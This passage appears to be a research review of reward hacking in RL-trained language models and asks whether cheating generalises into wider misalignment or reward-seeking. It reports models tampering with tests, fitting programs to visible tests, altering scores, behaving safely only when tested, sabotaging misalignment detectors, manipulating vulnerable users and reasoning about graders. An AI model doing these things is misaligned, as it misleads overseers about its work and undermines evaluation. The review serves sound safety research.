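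The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model judged whether each program that passed the visible tests had cheated, for instance by storing the answers to those tests. Of the passing programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 4% cheated before any training and 41% after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% to 38%. The rates were lower on a harder set of programming problems, but the pattern was similar.

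The imitated examples could explain part of such a rise, but not for Qwen3-8B, whose rate on HumanEval went from 3% after the imitation stage to 17% after reinforcement learning. Another experiment also points to the rewards as the cause. Subtracting up to 0.75 points from the reward for cheating on the puzzle lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

The form of cheating changed between the two settings. On the puzzle, this model had almost always tampered with the test, whereas on HumanEval the models wrote programs to fit the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit rewards rather than a particular technique. That conclusion may be too strong, because the programming problems had the same layout as the puzzle, and a model that has read a lot of code probably knows several ways to cheat on a test. Training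 may have made it more willing to use a familiar trick on a familiar-looking task, which is a much narrower habit than searching any environment for flaws.

### Training on some exploits and testing on others

Researchers can separate these possibilities by training a model on several kinds of exploit and testing it on kinds it has not practised. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. The researchers trained models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 of these kinds, then tested them on the other 13.

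GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt asked them to look for one. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the flaw in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%. Both had become able to find unfamiliar exploits, but only GPT-OSS 20B had developed much of a tendency to do so unprompted. Testing the models only with prompts that asked them to cheat would have missed this difference.

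All the training examples showed exploits, and the researchers did not vary how many kinds of exploit they included. Comparing a run on one kind with a run on 13, using the same total number of examples in each, would have shown whether more varied flaws produce a more general habit of exploiting them.

The training in this test was also supervised. When EleutherAI tried reinforcement learning on Qwen models, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of that rise came from honest programs with bugs that weak tests had missed. Errors of this kind did not spread in Zhang's MBPP experiment, perhaps because a model that makes an honest mistake is not practising anything that would help it cheat elsewhere.

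*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* found wider transfer, again after supervised training. Its dataset of deliberately harmless exploits consisted of conversations in which an assistant gave poor answers that scored well by a stated measure, using a variety of techniques across 35 low-stakes tasks. The trained models went on to exploit unfamiliar reward functions, and they preferred graders who were likely to overlook poor work. They also cheated at chess in a computer environment, where they first had to examine the program that ran the game and find a weakness in it. Because this took some searching, it is closer to a general habit of seeking exploits than fitting a program to its visible tests is. But examples written to demonstrate exploits can teach a model to cheat in tasks where it might never have discovered an exploit on its own.

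*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used reinforcement learning to train models on four "vulnerability games", each with a different flaw. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to claim that wrong answers were correct, to copy text because an automatic measure rewarded overlap, and to alter a score they could access. The paper describes the transfer between games as "structured but limited", which fits poorly with either a single habit that works everywhere or four completely separate tricks. In some games, task performance stayed the same or improved while the exploit spread, so a developer who watched only the scores would have seen nothing wrong. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, some models gave up correct solutions as they turned to cheating.

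### Whether the spread goes beyond exploits

Anthropic's 2025 study, in which a model went from hacking coding tasks to sabotage, suggests that training on flawed rewards can change more than a model's willingness to cheat. The model knew a few exploits in advance, from synthetic documents or its prompt, and these worked on every task, so the flaws were similar across tasks. According to thezvi, the other misbehaviour appeared at the same point in training where the model learned to hack. When the researchers asked the model to work on the code for their own study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misalignment.

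The researchers also tried five additions to the training prompt. When the prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The rewards and their flaws had not changed, so the new prompt must have altered what the model learned from being rewarded. Plausibly, a model that cheats against its instructions learns to act against its developers' wishes, while one that cheats with permission learns only that cheating is allowed in this setting.

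If that is right, developers can partly control the connection between errors even where they cannot control the flaws, though this may be difficult in practice. In Countdown-Code, instructing the model to exploit the flaw during training, then removing the instruction for testing, nearly eliminated cheating at test time, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. The timing of the message may matter too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions an experiment by Jose and Stastny in which documents telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once the model had learned to hack.

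Khursheed and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt that hacking usually leads to anything worse. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on coding environments that could all be exploited, in several different ways, without first teaching it about exploits. After training, its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a program could pass only by cheating. Yet egregious misalignment stayed near zero, and harmful actions became only slightly more common in a test of how the model behaved as an agent.

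Even the cheating spread unevenly, rising only slightly on similar tasks from real software projects and on simple written tasks whose prompts revealed a grading method that could be gamed. The model already cheated often on the written tasks, which left less room for an increase. Still, a strong general tendency to look for exploits should have produced clearer increases on both.

Khursheed and colleagues' result could differ from Anthropic's because of the model, the environments or the advance knowledge of exploits, and no experiment has varied all three. Anthropic's comparison of prompts is better evidence about cause because it changed one thing within one set-up. It shows that hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour. Khursheed and colleagues show that this doesn't always happen, at least for one model of modest size, and their case may be closer to training in which nobody mentions exploits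 to the model.

Another experiment tested whether training a model on explicit principles first would make it resist learning to cheat. Before training in the coding environments, some copies of gpt-oss-20b were trained on a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat on the programming tasks. On the written tasks, which were unlike the training environments, they cheated about half as often as the ordinary model after the same reinforcement learning. The earlier training therefore seems to have limited how far the cheating spread, though it didn't stop the model from learning to cheat where the reward favoured it.

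### Mixing flawed and sound environments

In nearly all these experiments, every environment had a flawed reward, whereas developers try to make most of their rewards sound. For real training, it matters more whether adding environments with sound rewards would weaken the habit of exploiting flaws than how large the effect is when every reward is exploitable.

According to thezvi's account of the Anthropic study, diluting by 50% roughly halved the impact; the account gives the example of a run where reward hacking fails half the time. However, the study appears to have diluted the documents that taught the model about exploits, by mixing them with ordinary text. If so, the result shows that less exposure to the idea of hacking led to less misbehaviour, but provides little evidence about the effect of mixing flawed and sound environments.

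In some runs, Khursheed and colleagues mixed in correct rewards. Questions about the constitution made up about a quarter of each training step, and a judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution's rules. Some questions were about gaming a measure, so this training directly rewarded the principle that the coding environments undermined. The models cheated on the programming tasks at least as much as they did after training on the flawed environments alone.

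The formula for the habit suggests that this was a hard test. If f is three-quarters and g is 0.5, as in the earlier example, the habit increases total reward unless it loses more than 1.5 points in each sound task, which is impossible when rewards range from 0 to 1. The questions were also single exchanges in plain language, while the cheating took place over many steps in a programming environment. A policy can easily distinguish the two, and cheating on code doesn't lower its reward in a conversation about honesty. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that correct rewards in multi-step environments, or simply more of them, might work better.

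Similarly, in the Anthropic study, safety training on ordinary chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The paper lists more diverse safety training among its effective remedies. It presumably helped because the misbehaviour lost reward in some of the added situations.

Two other experiments used the same kind of task for the right and the wrong rewards. In one, Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests that they had rewritten as mathematics problems. These made up half of each batch. The other half did not have this form, and the model lost reward there if it complied with a harmful request. Within 60 steps, the share of new mathematical requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82%. The share rose somewhat for requests disguised as code, but barely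 at all for those presented as a story or asked plainly.

The correctly rewarded half of the batch may have limited the spread, although we can't be sure without a run that leaves it out. It did not stop the policy from learning the wrong behaviour from the other half. The policy could recognise the mathematical form, so it learned to comply with requests in that form and refuse others, and the two sets of rewards hardly opposed each other.

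*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports the same outcome with a more extreme mixture, in which only 2% of users were open to manipulation and the feedback from almost everyone was sound. The models learned to identify and manipulate the vulnerable users while behaving appropriately with the rest. If the models had been unable to tell users apart, training would have favoured manipulation only if the ratings it gained from the 2% outweighed the ratings it lost from the other 98%.

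Sound environments can therefore fail to prevent exploits in two ways. A habit that barely reduces reward in the sound environments can spread through all of them, as the word "Certainly" did in Egashira and colleagues' sums. A habit that reduces reward more may disappear from the sound environments but persist in the flawed ones, if the policy can tell them apart. Dilution works best when the two kinds of environment look alike and cheating greatly reduces reward in the sound ones, as it did in the same sums when "python" earned its undeserved reward only half the time.

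Coding environments could meet both conditions. A developer might give two groups of tasks the same files and instructions but make the tests tamper-proof in only one group, so that a policy that tries to tamper there wastes its attempt at the task. The developer could then vary the size of the tamper-proof group to see whether there is a threshold like the one in the formula, and vary the number of kinds of flaw in the other group to see whether different exploits strengthen a common habit or compete for the policy's limited practice.

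Removing particular tasks may be more practical than adding sound ones. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few reference runs to predict when hacking will start in a new coding run, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts hack. Some training prompts contributed far more to hacking than others. In later runs, selecting prompts with a lower predicted risk delayed hacking and improved performance on the real task. A higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily mean an earlier start, so counting early exploits would not have been enough to predict it.

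## Whether more environments teach a model to pursue the reward itself

A policy that searches every environment for flaws wastes time in those that have none. It might be more efficient to work out what the grader will reward and then do that, whether it is the intended behaviour or an exploit. *Reward-seeking* is this general habit of choosing actions by reasoning about what will earn reward, whatever the task.

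### The one thing all environments share

Training on more varied environments might remove proxies like the one the CoinRun agents learned and leave reward-seeking in their place. Running to the right helps in one platform game, and testing unusual inputs helps in programming, but working out what earns reward could help in every task. As a developer adds environments, each narrow habit applies to a smaller share of the training, while the policy can practise reasoning about reward in all of it.

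This fits Ngo and colleagues' rule of thumb that policies tend to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Besides accidental correlations and consistent reward errors, they describe a third source of wrong goals, the feedback mechanism itself. A policy might learn the goal of maximising the number its supervisor records. This could happen even if every reward in training were correct, because a strategy that directly influences the reward scores well under any reward function.

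Varied training levels corrected the CoinRun agents because running past the coin lost reward in some of them. Reward-seeking is harder to correct this way. A policy that predicts the reward accurately earns as much as a policy with the intended goal when the reward is right, because it acts as intended, and earns more when the reward is wrong. So there is no training situation where the intended policy would earn more, unless the reward-seeker misjudges the reward or wastes effort guessing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why widening the training distribution may not remove reward-seeking. Searching for levels with high regret would fail for the same reason, since an accurate reward-seeker has no regret.

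### Human feedback on diverse tasks

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, gave an influential version of the argument. She imagines a company that takes only the obvious safety precautions and trains one model by reinforcement learning on a wide variety of difficult tasks, using human ratings and other measures of performance. The model becomes able to automate scientific research and understands its own training in detail. Cotra expects such a model to do whatever earns the most reward, including deceiving raters where their judgement is predictably wrong.

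Cotra considers whether diversity would prevent this. A company might use raters with very different knowledge, values and biases, hoping that their errors cancel out and the model learns to be honest. It could also add artificial variety, for instance by having the model talk to a Democrat while a Republican rates the answers. She accepts that a model might manipulate people less if it couldn't tell who was rating it. But she expects a capable model to pick up clues about the rater, and she points out that some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone. In the terms used earlier, the model could learn local exceptions for the raters it recognises and exploit the errors that all raters share.

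Cotra also argues that diversity could make a model more likely to pursue the reward itself. On a narrow set of tasks, a few simple rules may earn nearly all the reward, and a careful developer might arrange the tasks so that the rule "be helpful, honest and harmless" always earned the most reward. Fixed rules fail more often in a varied set with many tricky tasks. As an invented example, suppose fixed rules earn 0.9 on familiar tasks and 0.4 on unfamiliar ones, while a model that works out each time how to get the reward earns 0.8 on both. The fixed rules earn less overall once more than 20% of the tasks are unfamiliar.

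The same numbers would apply to a model that worked out what the user wanted each time, so this part of the argument shows only that variety favours flexible reasoning over fixed rules. Cotra's case for reward-seeking in particular relies on errors in the reward. An honest model can at best earn as much reward as a reward-seeking one, and it earns less wherever the raters are wrong in a way that the model can predict. Cotra suspects that reward-seeking would be more likely even if both earned the same reward, but she does not defend that claim in the essay.

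She also does not insist that the model would want reward for its own sake. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people ended up wanting companionship and prestige. A model could likewise acquire other motives that happen to produce high-reward behaviour throughout training.

### Whether reward becomes the aim

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses the same comparison with evolution to argue that selecting for reward doesn't by itself produce agents that care about reward. In Turner's account, a reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot was probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Training strengthens reasoning about reward only if the robot was already acting on such reasoning. Turner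 sees no more reason to expect that at the start of training than to expect a robot in a blue room to act on thoughts about blue walls.

He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

Variety weakens this second point, because a new environment with a blue goal breaks the link with red. Turner similarly concedes that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks may reinforce reasoning about reward, while each task-specific habit is reinforced only in its own setting. He replies that such training selects equally for agents that carry out the rewarded activities, and that wanting reward is only one possible motive for doing so.

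Turner's first point is weaker for language models. They are trained on text about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so they may sometimes reason about reward from the start. Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and he has since become less sceptical because of it.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a model that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A model can reason about its grader all the time without this preference, for example if it treats the grader's standards as the best evidence of what it should do. The rest is about how often a model reasons about reward at the start, how much that reasoning helps, and how far the habit carries over between tasks.

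### A race between two skills

*Physics of RL* (2026) puts these quantities into a toy model. It divides attempts at a task into those where the policy reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. If p is the probability of the first kind, then

expected reward = p × reward-seeking skill + (1 − p) × local skill

The *reward-seeking skill* is the average reward of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, and the *local skill* is the average reward of the other attempts. The second is called "local" because those attempts are assumed to rely on habits that may not work elsewhere. The *skill gap* is the reward-seeking skill minus the local skill.

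Suppose p is 1%, the reward-seeking skill is 0.6 and the local skill is 0.4. Attempts that involve reasoning about reward do better, so training makes them more common. But 99 attempts in 100 practise the local skill, so it improves faster at first. If the local skill reaches the ceiling they share while reward-seeking is still rare, reward-seeking loses its advantage.

A skill's *learnability* is how fast it improves with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become the dominant skill if it starts out stronger than the local skill and the local skill doesn't improve too quickly. Even if it doesn't start out stronger, it can become dominant if it is learnable enough to overtake the local skill.

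Additional environments affect this race through *transfer*, where practice in one environment also changes the policy's behaviour in others. If all environments are alike, the model behaves as it would with one environment, except that the learnabilities rise with the number of environments. Adding environments then speeds up the learning of whatever transfers well. If reasoning about reward transfers well and the local skills hardly transfer, reward-seeking wins once there are enough environments. The smallest number of environments at which this happens is the *critical diversity*, which is higher if the policy rarely reasons about reward at the start.

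A simplified calculation, not taken from *Physics of RL*, illustrates the idea. If p is the frequency of reward-seeking, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half. Suppose reward-seeking has an advantage in each environment until the local skill catches up, and that by then training there has raised the log-odds of reward-seeking by 0.05 in every environment. A policy that starts at 1% has log-odds of −4.6, so it reaches one half after about 92 environments. A policy that starts at 0.1% needs about 138.

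| Environments | Final frequency, starting from 1% | Final frequency, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 60% | 13% |
| 150 | 95% | 64% |
| 200 | 99.6% | 96% |

Reward-seeking rises fairly abruptly, from 11% of attempts after training on 50 environments to 95% after training on 150. A developer who had seen only the 11% result might not expect such a large increase.

The calculation also assumes that each new environment comes with enough attempts for its local skill to catch up. If the total budget covers only 60 such environments, the log-odds can rise by at most 3, and a policy that starts at 1% can reach only about 17%. Spreading the same attempts over 600 environments would not raise this figure, because each one would contribute less.

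In this illustration, a pattern that starts ten times rarer needs 46 more environments. *Physics of RL* reports a much steeper increase. Its plot of critical diversity against starting probability is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so making the pattern ten times rarer multiplies the critical diversity by a roughly constant factor. If that factor were ten, a requirement of 92 environments would become 920. The increase is probably steeper because a rare pattern gets little practice and so improves slowly, which the illustration ignores.

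*Physics of RL* also reports simulations in which the environments differ and there is more transfer between similar ones. Critical diversity followed the same kind of line, provided that reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred no worse than the local skills. The simulations were calibrated to keep the numbers manageable, so only the slopes are meaningful. They can't be used to predict whether a real run with 147 environments, like the one that produced Avalon-M1, would be above or below the threshold.

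### How much depends on the assumptions

The head start is the easiest assumption to doubt. A policy has to play good chess to win, however much it reasons about the scoring. One commenter on *Physics of RL* argues that if reward-seeking depends on skill at the task itself, training would do little to reinforce the extra reasoning. Another suggests that motives tied to a particular task may make the best strategies easier to find. Reasoning about reward probably helps most when the instructions are vague or the grader has unusual standards, so the size of the head start could depend on how clearly developers write their tasks.

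The toy model also assumes that practising one skill never improves the other, which its author calls unrealistic. If local skills helped reward-seeking attempts but not the reverse, reward-seeking would win more easily. If each helped the other, reward-seeking's advantage might shrink.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* finds that what a policy learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to explore first. Similarly, in the puzzle experiment, most models that almost never cheated at the start failed to learn an exploit that was always available.

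The most serious problem is that skills other than reward-seeking may also transfer. As a commenter points out, arithmetic works in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of reading instructions carefully, planning ahead and checking one's work. The toy model counts all of these as local skills unless the policy also reasons about reward. If they transfer as well as reward-seeking does, adding environments strengthens both these skills and reward-seeking.

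There is evidence that such skills grow with variety. *RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on environment collections of different sizes and tested them on 50 unseen environments. Larger collections consistently led to better results. A single environment could already generate unlimited problems, so the improvement did not come simply from more data. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* reports that a model trained on 20,000 problems from four synthetic programming environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. Guessing what a checker will accept helps little with a mathematics problem that has one right answer, so at least some of what transferred was probably ordinary reasoning.

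A more realistic comparison would therefore include a third habit, a general one of working out what the user or developer intends. Variety should favour this habit over local ones just as much as it favours reward-seeking. Reward errors could then determine which of the two general habits training favours. Both lead to the same actions in sound environments, apart from the extra reasoning about the grader that reward-seeking involves, but reward-seeking gets more reward in flawed ones. Because the extra reasoning is such a small disadvantage in sound environments, the earlier formula for exploit-seeking suggests that training would favour reward-seeking even if only a few environments in a hundred were flawed. Repairing rewards would still help, although few developers could be confident of repairing enough of them.

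### Reasoning about reward during o3's training

A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found early signs of this kind of reasoning in OpenAI's o3 model. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined how it developed, using versions of the model saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test responses in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tests.

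The researchers also measured *metagaming*, a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task's story, because a model can recognise a test without seeking reward. Metagaming increased on tests of both alignment and capabilities. In one task, the model considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for a requirement. The model also became more likely to search its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

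In one scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare in the training environments over this period. Reasoning about reward therefore grew even though exploits earned the model little visible reward, as we would expect if such reasoning also helps in sound environments. Some of it may be harmless, since a programmer who asks what hidden tests might check for could use the answer to write a better program.

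The motive behind such reasoning is hard to identify. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning would support almost any interpretation, because it speculated at such length about what its testers wanted it to think. Written reasoning may also leave out considerations that affect the model's behaviour. In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capabilities training and the release of o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for its behaviour or had stopped mentioning the grader. In an impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

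### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues avoided relying on written reasoning. They changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed. To do this, they trained two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain behaviour and another authority preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The study's online summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

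grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both authorities and negative for one that follows the other authority. The comparison matters because documents about a behaviour can make a model think of it more often, regardless of who is said to prefer it.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. A late version of o3 from the capabilities training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a grader gap of 78 points. An early version broke its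 promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, a gap of 16 points.

The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. Training thus made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

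Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. Another organisation had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards, which raised its grader gap on one programming habit from 33 to 86 points. This suggests that learning exploits can strengthen reward-seeking, but Kimi K2.5, also trained to hack rewards, changed much less.

These experiments are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behaviour depend on what it thinks a grader wants. They do not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because the measure also counts a model that pleases its grader for some other purpose. Højmark and colleagues worry that such a model would behave unpredictably when nobody is grading it. *Physics of RL* allows for a milder outcome, in which the model works out what a good grader would reward and does that.

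### More training or more variety

None of these experiments measured how reward-seeking changes with the number of environments. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, and Højmark and colleagues, compared earlier and later versions of a model from one training run, so they varied the amount of training. *RLVE* varied the number of environments but measured only performance.

The rise during o3's training doesn't show whether more environments teach a model to pursue reward, because the toy model can produce such a rise with few environments as well as with many. Reward-seeking becomes more common while it has an advantage, even if local skills later catch up. A developer would have to check whether the rise stops at a higher level when there are more environments.

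*Physics of RL* proposes experiments on small language models, because its author doubts that the assumptions could be isolated in a full-scale training run. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward helps, then train a model to reason that way some of the time. Next, they would run reinforcement learning in each environment separately and measure how far the skills learned there transfer to the other environments. Finally, they would train on groups of environments and check whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting frequency when the group is larger.

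Researchers could use the grader gap as the outcome in these experiments, so that the result would not depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. They should also keep the total number of attempts fixed, to separate the effect of variety from that of extra training. Running the series twice, once with accurate rewards and once with a few flawed ones, would show whether variety alone favours reward-seeking, or whether the model learns reward-seeking over a general habit of doing what was intended only when some rewards are wrong.
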